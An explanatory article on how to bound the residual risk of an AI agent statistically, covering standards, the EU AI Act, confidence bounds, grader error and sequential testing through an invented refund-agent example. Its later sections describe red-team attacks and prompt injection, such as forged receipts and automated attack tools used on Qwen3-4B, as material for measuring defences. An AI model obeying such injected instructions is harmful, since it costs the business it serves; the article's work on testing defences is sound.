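# Bounding the residual risk of an AI product at a stated confidence level

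## What does it mean to bound the residual risk of an AI product?

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a product after its safeguards are in place. The term comes from safety engineering, and European law now applies it to some AI systems. Bounding residual risk means stating a limit on the remaining harm or loss and how strongly the evidence supports that limit. For an AI product, the statement would be roughly that losses will not exceed a given amount in a year, at a given confidence level. Whether anyone can truthfully make that statement depends first on what its words mean, and people often confuse several meanings.

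### Residual risk in standards and in law

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), a guide for drafting safety standards, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after risk reduction measures. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a product's failure rate alone does not fully describe its risk. The guide also rules out zero risk as a target, because every product includes hazards and so carries some residual risk. Makers instead aim for "tolerable risk", the level that a society accepts in a given context based on its current values.

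The definition leaves open whose safeguards count. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, separates the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user has added more. With AI products the difference can be large. A vendor may filter a model's outputs, and the company that buys the product may then require a human to approve anything expensive. A bound that holds with human approval may not hold for the product as the vendor shipped it. Computer security uses the same concept for risks from attackers. NIST's *residual risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, refers to the risk that remains after security measures are applied.

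ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard ISO 14971, covers software as well as hardware. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The EU's AI Act follows the same pattern. Its Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. Paragraph 5, as currently worded in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires measures such that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no threshold for that judgement and does not specify who makes it. Paragraph 8 comes closer to a bound, since it requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. Someone must therefore set a limit before the test, but the article does not specify its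 value. Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, so "overall residual risk" in the Act does not cover everything that could go wrong.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

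Those standards are unlikely to set an acceptable level of risk. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management. Their draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), repeats the medical-device formula almost word for word. It requires providers to establish objective criteria but specifies no acceptable level.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) find the same gap in the American and Chinese frameworks. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs for which it must hold, and that engineers then test whether the system meets it. They compare the first step to setting a speed limit, which accepts a certain number of accidents in exchange for mobility. This division is sound regardless of their test method, which relies on a statistical assumption that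 language models often violate. Testing can only show whether a product stays under a limit that someone has already chosen, so a society has to decide separately how much risk to accept.

### The refund agent and four kinds of bound

The refund agent, an invented example, is an AI agent that handles customer service for an online retailer. It holds 1,000,000 conversations a year and can refund at most $500 in each. A failure is a refund that the retailer's policy forbids. The failure rate is the probability that one conversation produces a failure, and the exposure is the number of conversations in the period the claim covers.

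The agent probably falls outside Article 9. Customer refunds are not among the areas that Legal 500 lists for Annex III, and the amending regulation, in the text on EUR-Lex, does not treat systems that serve solely for user assistance or service efficiency as having a safety function. The loss also falls on the business, not on anyone's health or rights, and ISO 14971 expressly excludes business risk. The definition still applies, because a forbidden refund has a probability and a severity. The severity is measured in dollars, which makes it easier to work with than the severity of most harms.

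Suppose the agent makes a forbidden refund in 1 out of 10,000 conversations, and each one costs the full $500. At least four different limits could be called "a bound on its risk".

The simplest bound is on the failure rate, such as at most 1 in 10,000. It doesn't include an amount of money or a period of time, so the same rate could mean a trivial loss for a small shop and a serious one for a large chain.

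Multiplying by exposure and by cost gives the expected yearly loss, which here is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × $500 = $50,000. This is the average over many imagined years, and the loss in a single year can be far from it.

A retailer worried about bad years would want to know the loss that only 1 year in 100 exceeds, known in finance as the 99% value-at-risk. If failures are independent, the yearly count very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, with an average of 100. The count exceeds 124 in fewer than 1 year in 100, so the value-at-risk is the cost of 124 failures, or $62,000.

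The last figure is the worst possible loss, $500 million, which would occur if every conversation ended in a forbidden $500 refund. Calculating it requires no failure rate and no tests of the model, only a limit on the number of conversations and a loss ceiling, which is a limit on the cost of one failure, enforced by a technical or contractual control. The figure is safe to assert but hard to use because it is ten thousand times the expected loss.

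The failure rate and the expected loss do not determine how bad a bad year can be. If the same agent had one hidden fault instead of scattered errors, that fault might cause 5,000 forbidden refunds in 1 year out of 50 before anyone noticed, or 20,000 in 1 year out of 200. Either way, the long-run average would be 100 forbidden refunds a year, the same as with scattered errors.

| Bound | Scattered, independent failures | One fault, 1 year in 50 | One fault, 1 year in 200 |
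|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (long-run) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss exceeded in at most 1 year in 100 | $62,000 | $2.5 million | $0 |
| Worst possible yearly loss | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |

The 1-in-100 loss for the rarest fault is zero because the fault causes no loss in 199 years out of 200, even though it costs $10 million in the bad year. Risk analysts therefore often prefer the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss across the worst 1% of years, which is $5 million for this fault. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents before they go live, allows it as one summary of risk, alongside the probability of harm and the mean cost. A seller who quotes only one of these figures may mislead the buyer even if the figure is accurate.

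### Two probabilities in one claim

A full claim about residual risk states two probabilities, as in "with 95% confidence, the chance that a year's losses exceed $62,000 is at most 1%". The 1% is an upper limit on the chance of losses that large, given how the agent behaves and which customers it meets. Nobody knows the true chance, so it has to be inferred from evidence, and the claim includes a 95% confidence level because that inference can be wrong.

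In symbols, let L be the year's loss, m the limit in dollars and a the chance of exceeding it that the buyer will tolerate. The claim about the product is

Pr(L > m) ≤ a.

The upper confidence bound, U, is the highest value of Pr(L > m) that the data do not rule out at the chosen confidence level. The data support the claim if U is no greater than a. Levy and Perl likewise distinguish the tolerated failure probability, one in a billion, from the confidence level, 0.99.

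Improving each of the two numbers takes different work. More testing can raise the confidence or tighten U, but it doesn't make the agent any safer. A better safeguard lowers the real chance of a large loss, but there is no evidence that it has until somebody tests the new version. A vendor who advertises "losses under $62,000, with 99% certainty" has given only one of the two numbers, and the reader cannot tell which.

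### Confidence and belief

The confidence level is also easy to misread. In the frequentist interpretation, which treats probability as a long-run frequency, it is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if testers repeated it many times. It is not the probability that this particular product is safe. That would be a degree of belief, which is the Bayesian interpretation of probability, and it would depend on what one believed before the test.

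Suppose an agent passes a test only if it has no failures in 300 sample conversations. An agent that fails in 1% of conversations would pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Passing therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that an agent's failure rate is below 1%.

Suppose a buyer faces a market of 100 such agents. Ninety are bad, with a failure rate of 1%, and ten are good, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. On average, 4.4 of the bad agents and 9.7 of the good ones pass the test, so an agent that passes has about a 31% chance of being bad. If instead ten agents are bad and ninety are good, that chance drops to about 0.6%. False certification means passing a product whose true failure rate is above the limit. Its probability differs between the two markets by a factor of more than fifty because their shares of bad agents differ, even though the test, its result and the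 95% confidence level are the same.

A Bayesian can state a degree of belief directly, without referring to repeated tests, but must declare a prior, the belief held before the data came in. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely ends up 95.1% sure that the rate is below 1%, which is almost the frequentist figure. The two figures are this close because of that particular prior. A buyer with good reason to distrust the vendor should end up less sure, and a vendor with a long record on similar products could argue for more. The frequentist version is better suited to a claim that strangers must rely on, because nobody needs to agree on a prior. However, it doesn't tell buyers what most of them want to know, which is how likely the failure rate is to be below the bound.

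Even for a reader who does hold the belief, the overall risk can be higher than the bound. Suppose a retailer is 95% sure that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 1%. If the bound is wrong, that chance could be as high as 100%. The retailer's overall probability of exceeding the limit could then be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or just under 6%, with most of it coming from the 5% chance that the bound is wrong.

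### Who wants the claim, and what it must pass through

Zhao and colleagues list the institutions that absorb the risk of an agent's actions: insurers, certifiers, the people who approve deployments, and the courts that allocate liability. They argue that all of these need a stated loss, evidence and a measure of uncertainty before the agent acts. But these institutions do not all need the same bound. A retailer choosing between the agent and human staff would compare expected yearly loss with wages saved, while an insurer must also ask whether it could pay for a bad year. A certifier who has to pass or fail a product will find a limit on the failure rate easiest to apply. Regulators under Article 9 care about health, safety and fundamental rights, for which dollars may be the wrong unit.

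Whoever asks, the claim depends on three inferences: from a test result to a failure rate in testing, from that rate to a failure rate in use, and from the rate in use to a loss. In the example of the 300 clean conversations, the test result is only that the grader (the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is a failure) saw no failures. If the grader misses nothing and the conversations are independent draws from one source, the upper bound on the failure rate in testing is just under 1%, at 95% confidence.

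Applying the rate to real use also assumes that real conversations resemble the test conversations. Zhao and colleagues caution that a test campaign may not match deployment. Levy and Perl limit their certificate to inputs inside the tested range and exclude deliberate attacks, so it does not cover a customer who has learned how to talk the agent into refunds.

Expressing the risk in money requires the other elements of risk that ISO/IEC set out: exposure, severity, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm, for example by reversing a wrong refund before the bank pays it. Units can be mismatched at this step. In Levy and Perl's example of a car braking system, the limit is one failure per billion hours of operation, but the test measures failures per altered camera image. Their formula weights each condition by how often it occurs but doesn't include the number of images the camera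 processes in an hour.

If the refund agent fails in just under 1% of 1,000,000 conversations a year, and each failure loses up to $500, the expected yearly loss could be just under $5 million. Even if every assumption holds, 300 flawless test conversations cannot support a smaller figure. To bring it down to $50,000, the retailer would need a bound on the failure rate a hundred times tighter, which would take many more test conversations.

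## How many tests does it take to bound a failure rate?

Suppose the refund agent has a true failure rate p, and every test conversation is an independent draw from the same source. One conversation ends without a failure with probability 1 − p, so n conversations all end without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails often is unlikely to produce a long run without failures, so such a run is evidence against high values of p.

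The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At any higher p, a clean run would be less likely than that. For 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.0998%, or just under 1 in 1,000.

The calculation can be simplified for mental arithmetic. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have seen no complications with a new procedure and are tempted to call it safe. Drug regulators apply the same rule when no cases of a side effect occur in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

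Solving for n instead of p gives the number of trials needed for a given limit. The last column shows the refund agent's maximum expected yearly loss at each limit, assuming that its failure rate is the same in use as in testing and that every failure costs $500.

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Highest expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
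| 1% | 299 | about 470 | $5 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | $500,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | $50,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 474,000 | $5,000 |

Making the limit on the failure rate ten times tighter takes ten times as many trials. To hold the expected loss to $50,000, the retailer needs almost 30,000 test conversations with no forbidden refunds.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), a summary of the company's safety tests, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections. If those requests were independent draws and the grader missed no failures, the failure rate on requests of that kind is below 1%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic ran the set in two settings, with and without its standard instructions to the model, but running the same 300 requests twice does not give 600 independent trials.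 The result also covers only single requests. In longer conversations, where a simulated user kept trying over several messages, the model responded unsafely in 1% of cases in one setting and 2% in the other.

### When some trials fail

Most tests of any size find something. The bound then comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For x failures in n trials, it finds the value of p at which x or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

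Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. With x = 0 the sum has one term, and the equation is the same as before. For large n and small p the solutions are about 3.0/n for no failures, 4.7/n for one and 7.8/n for three. One forbidden refund in 3,000 conversations therefore gives a bound of about 0.16%, and three give about 0.26%, although the observed rate with three is only 0.1%. Statisticians call the method exact because its confidence level never falls below the stated one, whatever the true rate is.

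Comparing published bounds requires knowing whether each is one-sided or two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided bound, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. With no failures in n trials, its upper limit is about 3.7/n, so the same 3,000 trials give 0.12% instead of 0.1%.

A test that tolerates no failures can also reject good products. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the agent's true failure rate is 0.01%, a tenth of that. The agent has only a 74% chance of completing 2,995 conversations without a failure. If the retailer decides beforehand to run about 4,740 conversations and accept up to one failure, the same agent passes 92% of the time, while an agent at the limit still passes only 5% of the time.

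A product that barely meets a limit cannot reliably demonstrate that it does. An agent that fails in exactly 1 conversation in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 29,956 conversations without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail about once in 284,000 conversations, or about 28 times less often than the limit allows.

### How far the public test suites reach

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites. Kaur claims no mathematical novelty. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security vendor's laboratory, but its figures are correct and can be checked with a calculator.

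For a product whose failure rate p is above the limit, the probability of false certification is again (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of completing StrongREJECT's 313 prompts without a failure. The chance is 59% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 12% for SafetyBench, the largest suite, which has 2,100. But at a failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the probability of false certification under 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

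Kaur describes the suites as three orders of magnitude too small for rare harms, which exaggerates the gap for most of them. The description is accurate for the smallest suite, XSTest, which has 250 prompts, at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The largest suite is 14 times too small at 1 in 10,000 and 143 times too small at 1 in 100,000. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, and XSTest's prompts are harmless requests that show whether a model refuses too much. A perfect score on either would not bound the rate of harmful outputs at all, as Kaur acknowledges.

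A test suite that is too small to support a particular claim still gives some bound on the failure rate. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, a laboratory can report that the failure rate on similar prompts is below 1 in 174, instead of "no harmful outputs observed".

### Related prompts and repeated answers

Test writers usually produce 3,000 conversations by varying a smaller set of scenarios. They might write 120 scenarios and generate 25 variations of each, changing the customer's name, the product and the tone. If the agent handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so the later variations add less information than the first.

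Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling scheme, divided by the variance that independent sampling would have given. For groups of m related trials it is

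1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 when trials in a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they always give the same result. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 25 variations per scenario and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the retailer's 3,000 conversations are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.34% for that sample size, instead of 0.1%. This figure is rough because the design effect corrects variances, not the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate and those rates vary around an average. For the same numbers, that model gives a bound of about 0.20%. Both methods show that 0.1% is too low, but their results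 differ enough that a vendor should say which one it used. In the extreme case of ρ = 1, the effective sample size is 120, the number of scenarios, and the bound is 2.5%.

Measured correlations can be higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI systems name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found ρ = 0.258. Its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. The subject is far from refunds, so this value of ρ doesn't transfer, but the example shows how much a raw count can overstate the evidence.

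The retailer also can't estimate ρ from a test in which every trial passes, because the scores don't vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for related questions by using how much scores vary within and between groups. For such a test, the formula returns a standard error of zero. The retailer would have to take ρ from an earlier version of the agent that did fail, or assume a pessimistic value.

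Repeated answers to one prompt are the most closely related trials, and published results sometimes confuse the number of prompts with the number of responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, there could have been 4 to 20 of them, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. A claim about use should rely on the rate per response, because responses are what users receive.

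For one test of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran 54 scenarios 200 times each against an automated attacker, for a total of 10,800 attempts. If the outcome depended entirely on the scenario, even a result with no failures would bound the failure rate on new scenarios at only about 5%.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got answers with different labels, such as a refusal in one run and full compliance in another. Larsen concludes that one response per prompt is not enough for a reliable safety assessment.

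That conclusion is right for a verdict on a particular prompt, such as whether a known loophole in the refund policy is closed, but not for the average failure rate across many conversations. If the tester draws a new prompt for every trial and samples one answer at the settings the product will use, the trials are independent and the simple bound applies without correction. With a budget of 3,000 answers, asking 3,000 prompts once each gives a tighter bound than asking 300 prompts ten times each. When an attacker adapts to earlier answers, the whole attack campaign counts as one independent trial.

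### Failures that the grader misses

The calculations so far assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, the observed failure rate is s × p, and a clean result bounds s × p. The tester divides that bound by s to get a bound on p. At a grader sensitivity of 80%, a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.125%, and restoring the 0.1% bound takes 3,744 clean trials instead of 2,995.

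Real graders can be much worse than 80%. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical model outputs to eight automatic graders. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the outputs by hand and judged 48 to be successful attacks. For four of the graders, the table shows how many of those 48 attacks each one missed, and what 3,000 clean trials would be worth if it missed forbidden refunds at the same rate.

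| Grader | Missed, out of 48 | Sensitivity | Bound from 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 94% | 0.11% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 85% | 0.12% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 56% | 0.18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 27% | 0.37% |

One person assigned the labels, and another annotator might have labeled some answers differently. But 23 of OpenAI Moderation's 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation, for which it has no category. An average sensitivity can therefore hide a type of failure that the grader never detects, and running more trials does not fix this. For example, a refund grader that reads the conversation but not the order records could miss every refund for an item the customer never bought.

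The sensitivity is itself an estimate. If the retailer tests its grader on 50 known forbidden refunds and it catches 40, the best estimate is 80%, but the true sensitivity could be lower. To keep 95% confidence overall, the retailer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the sensitivity and 2.5% for the failure rate. The lower limit on the sensitivity is then 66%, and the upper bound on the observed failure rate is 0.123%. Dividing the second by the first gives a bound of about 0.19% on the true failure rate, almost double the figure for a perfect grader.

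Having the same AI grader rate an item several times helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because a model that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it again.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for both false alarms and missed failures with a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978. It subtracts the false alarm rate from the observed failure rate, then divides the result by the sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. In *Noisy but Valid* (2026), Feng, Shen and colleagues turn the same relation into a pass-or-fail test. They estimate both error rates from a small set of human labels, adjust the failure limit to match, and make the test stricter to allow for uncertainty in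 those estimates.

Their main illustration uses a limit of 25%, but the method works poorly for failures as rare as the refund agent's. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the grader would flag 1.08% of conversations from an agent exactly at the 0.1% limit, and 1.00% from a perfect one. If the retailer had estimated the false alarm rate from 1,000 good conversations, the standard error of that estimate would be about 0.3 percentage points, roughly four times the difference between those two flag rates. Having a person check every flag is simpler. That means reviewing about 30 of 3,000 conversations, after which the retailer only has to correct for missed failures.

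### Stopping early and choosing the best run

The confidence level applies to the whole procedure, including the rule for when to stop. Suppose a tester recalculates the ordinary bound after each conversation and stops as soon as it falls below 1%. That can happen after 299 conversations with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of passing at 299 conversations and about an 11% chance of passing at one of these four points. If the tester keeps going long enough, the agent will eventually pass.

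Sequential methods let the tester check the results at any time without raising the error rate. One family works like a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and bets it, trial after trial, that the failure rate is below the limit, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly at the limit. If the rate is at or above the limit, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester who stops at $20 can therefore be at least 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, however many trials it took. Statisticians call these running bets e-processes. *CELEUS* (2026) applies them to language models and combines them with a method for choosing the most informative test cases.

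For the refund agent and a limit of 0.1%, the tester might bet that the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Each clean conversation multiplies the stake by 0.9999/0.999, and each failure divides it by ten. Without failures, the stake reaches $20 after 3,327 conversations, while a fixed-length test needs 2,995. One failure adds about 2,560 conversations. A tester who bets that the agent never fails also needs only 2,995, but loses the whole stake at the first failure.

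Other sequential methods cost far more when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously. The observed rate may differ from the true one by at most

√( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the allowed chance of error. The margin is the same whether the observed rate is 0% or 50%, so it ignores how little a rare event varies. With δ = 0.05 and no failures, it takes about 3.4 million trials to get below 0.1%. The guarantee is valid, but for a product like the refund agent it is more than a thousand times as expensive as it needs to be.

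A tester can also repeat the whole test. An agent that fails in 1% of conversations has about a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten separate runs of 300 conversations. A vendor who publishes only that run would report 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, when it is actually 1%. This can happen without dishonesty, since a team may repeat a test after changing a setting or fixing a bug in the test software, and keep only the last result. A buyer who sees one clean run cannot tell how many other runs there were.

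If the product was the same in every run, the vendor can fix this by counting all 3,000 conversations. Otherwise, it can state beforehand how many runs it will make and divide the allowed 5% chance of error among them. With ten runs, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of error, so showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 528 clean conversations per run instead of 299. Kaur recommends that laboratories register the harm categories, sampling plan and pass criteria in advance. This protects the buyer only if laboratories must also disclose every run they start.

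### How much a prior changes the answer

Using a vague Bayesian prior doesn't change the order of magnitude of the number of trials needed. A tester who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 2,994 clean trials to be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%, one fewer than before. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for someone with little information, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% and needs about 1,920. Both priors are supposedly neutral, but the numbers of trials they require differ by a factor of 1.6.

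Strong prior beliefs have a larger effect. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs instead of a complete prior. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the least confidence in the product.

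Suppose an assessor will say only that there is a 50% chance that the refund agent fails in at most 1 conversation in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts half its weight on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other half just above the limit of 0.1%. Each conversation without a failure slightly raises the odds of the lower rate, and it takes 3,270 of them to reach 95% confidence that the agent is within the limit. An assessor who began at 90% would need 830, and one who began at 10% would need 5,710.

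A single failure would invalidate this argument. Once it occurs, the least favourable prior puts the optimistic half of the weight on an agent that never fails. The failure has disproved that possibility, and no number of later successes restores the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes this effect and finds that the assessor has to state more detailed beliefs to avoid it.

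Some statisticians object to this kind of conservatism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic figure can distort any later decision that relies on it. A retailer using its own money can follow that advice by using its real beliefs about the vendor. But a vendor gains from optimism, and the buyer cannot check whether the vendor's stated belief is sincere. If the vendor publishes the number of trials, the number of failures and how related the trials were, each buyer can apply its own prior.

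Kaur also shows how the number of trials needed depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A clean run shifts the odds toward the lower of two possible failure rates, but only slightly when both are low. After 520 clean prompts, the odds that a model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2,000 fall by less than a quarter. A regulator who starts with even odds, and considers it a hundred times worse to release the riskier model than to delay the safer one, should wait until the odds of the higher rate have fallen to 1 to 100. That takes 915 clean trials if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 92,097 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

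## Why do failure rates before and after a fix not give a bound?

Suppose a security team attacks the refund agent 500 times and obtains a forbidden refund 100 times. The developers change the agent, the team runs the 500 attacks again, and 10 succeed. The company announces a 90% reduction in successful attacks.

This is good evidence that the agent improved. If the two runs are independent, the data are compatible with a true reduction in the failure rate of about 81% to 95%. But only the later run tested the agent that customers will now use. By the Clopper-Pearson method, its 10 failures in 500 trials give an upper bound of about 3.4% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. That bound would be the same whether 400 of the original attacks had succeeded or none had. The bound applies only to attacks like the 500 in the test, and it is not a bound on loss.

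### The same reduction with different losses

Two hypothetical retailers use this agent, each with 1,000,000 conversations a year. Fraudsters attack the first in 1 of every 10 conversations and the second in 1 of every million. In this example, each successful attack costs $500, and ordinary conversations never end in a forbidden refund.

| | Attacked in 1 conversation in 10 | Attacked in 1 in a million |
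|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 100,000 | 1 |
| Expected yearly loss before the fix (20%) | $10 million | $100 |
| Expected yearly loss after the fix (2%) | $1 million | $10 |
| The same, at the upper bound of 3.4% | $1.7 million | $17 |

Both retailers can truthfully report the same failure rates and the same 90% reduction, even though their expected losses differ 100,000-fold. The number of attacks can also change after the fix. If fraudsters respond to the lower success rate by attacking ten times as often, the expected loss stays the same.

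A percentage reduction alone also doesn't give the failure rate that remains. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was vulnerable 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A fix that cut each rate by 50% would leave Gemini at about 1.2% and Nemotron at about 47%.

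Some comparisons record even less information, only which of two options did better. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a record cannot determine the options' success rates. If two options succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the sequence of winners has the same distribution as it would with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, however many trials the tester runs. A retailer that kept only the winners could not tell an agent that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 80% of the time.

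In an extreme case from a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, independent runs of the model GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on the best recovery method 85.4% of the time, but the chosen method worked in only 1.4% of fresh attempts. The runs agreed because every method had failed.

### Retesting only the failures

A team that wants to save money may rerun only the cases that failed. This can produce a large reduction without any fix.

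Suppose 1,000 prompts each make the agent fail 10% of the time. On the first run, about 100 fail. If the team reruns those 100 on the unchanged agent, about 10 fail again, and the failure rate on "known failures" appears to have dropped by 90%. This effect is called regression to the mean. The 100 prompts failed the first time by chance, and they are no more likely than the other 900 to fail on a rerun.

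Real prompts differ, which makes the effect smaller. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, the expected failure rate when the team reruns the failures is

(average of pᵢ²) / (average of pᵢ).

With every pᵢ equal to 0.1, this is 0.01/0.1, or 10%. If instead 50 prompts always fail, 500 fail 10% of the time and the remaining 450 never fail, the first run still produces about 100 failures. Rerunning the prompts that failed then produces about 55, an apparent improvement of 45%. There is no false improvement only when each prompt either always fails or never fails, and Larsen's repeated runs showed that many prompts do neither.

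The simplest remedy is to rerun all 1,000 prompts. If that costs too much, the team can rerun the old version on the 100 failures and compare the new version's result with that rerun. If both versions fail on 10 of the 100, the comparison shows no improvement. Xu and colleagues similarly separate selection from measurement, using the first four of eight runs to select an option and the last four to measure how well it works.

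### Fixes built from the tests

Developers usually repair what their tests find. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that finds weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can patch them. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a library of such attacks. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it and uses it to train later models and safeguards.

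Rerunning the attacks that shaped a fix is sensible engineering, but it mostly measures whether the agent now resists those particular attacks. If 60 of the 100 successful attacks on the refund agent relied on a forged courier receipt, a rule against courier receipts would stop all 60 but would not stop an attack that used a forged letter from a bank.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small AI model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. In the worst case for each copy, attackers hijacked the copy trained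 on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection in 11.

A difference of 8 tasks in 40 could be due to chance, although the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. Their explanation is that attack tools tend to find one trick and then reword it, so thousands of successful attacks may contain only a few ideas. Simple attacks had also already defeated an unprotected model on all 40 tasks. Both copies faced the same tasks, so the comparison between them is fair, but neither 19 in 40 nor 11 in 40 estimates the failure rate on tasks in general.

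A developer can avoid most of this problem by keeping some kinds of attack out of the repair work. Holding back individual prompts isn't enough if the agent has trained on a reworded version of each.

### Severity and new faults

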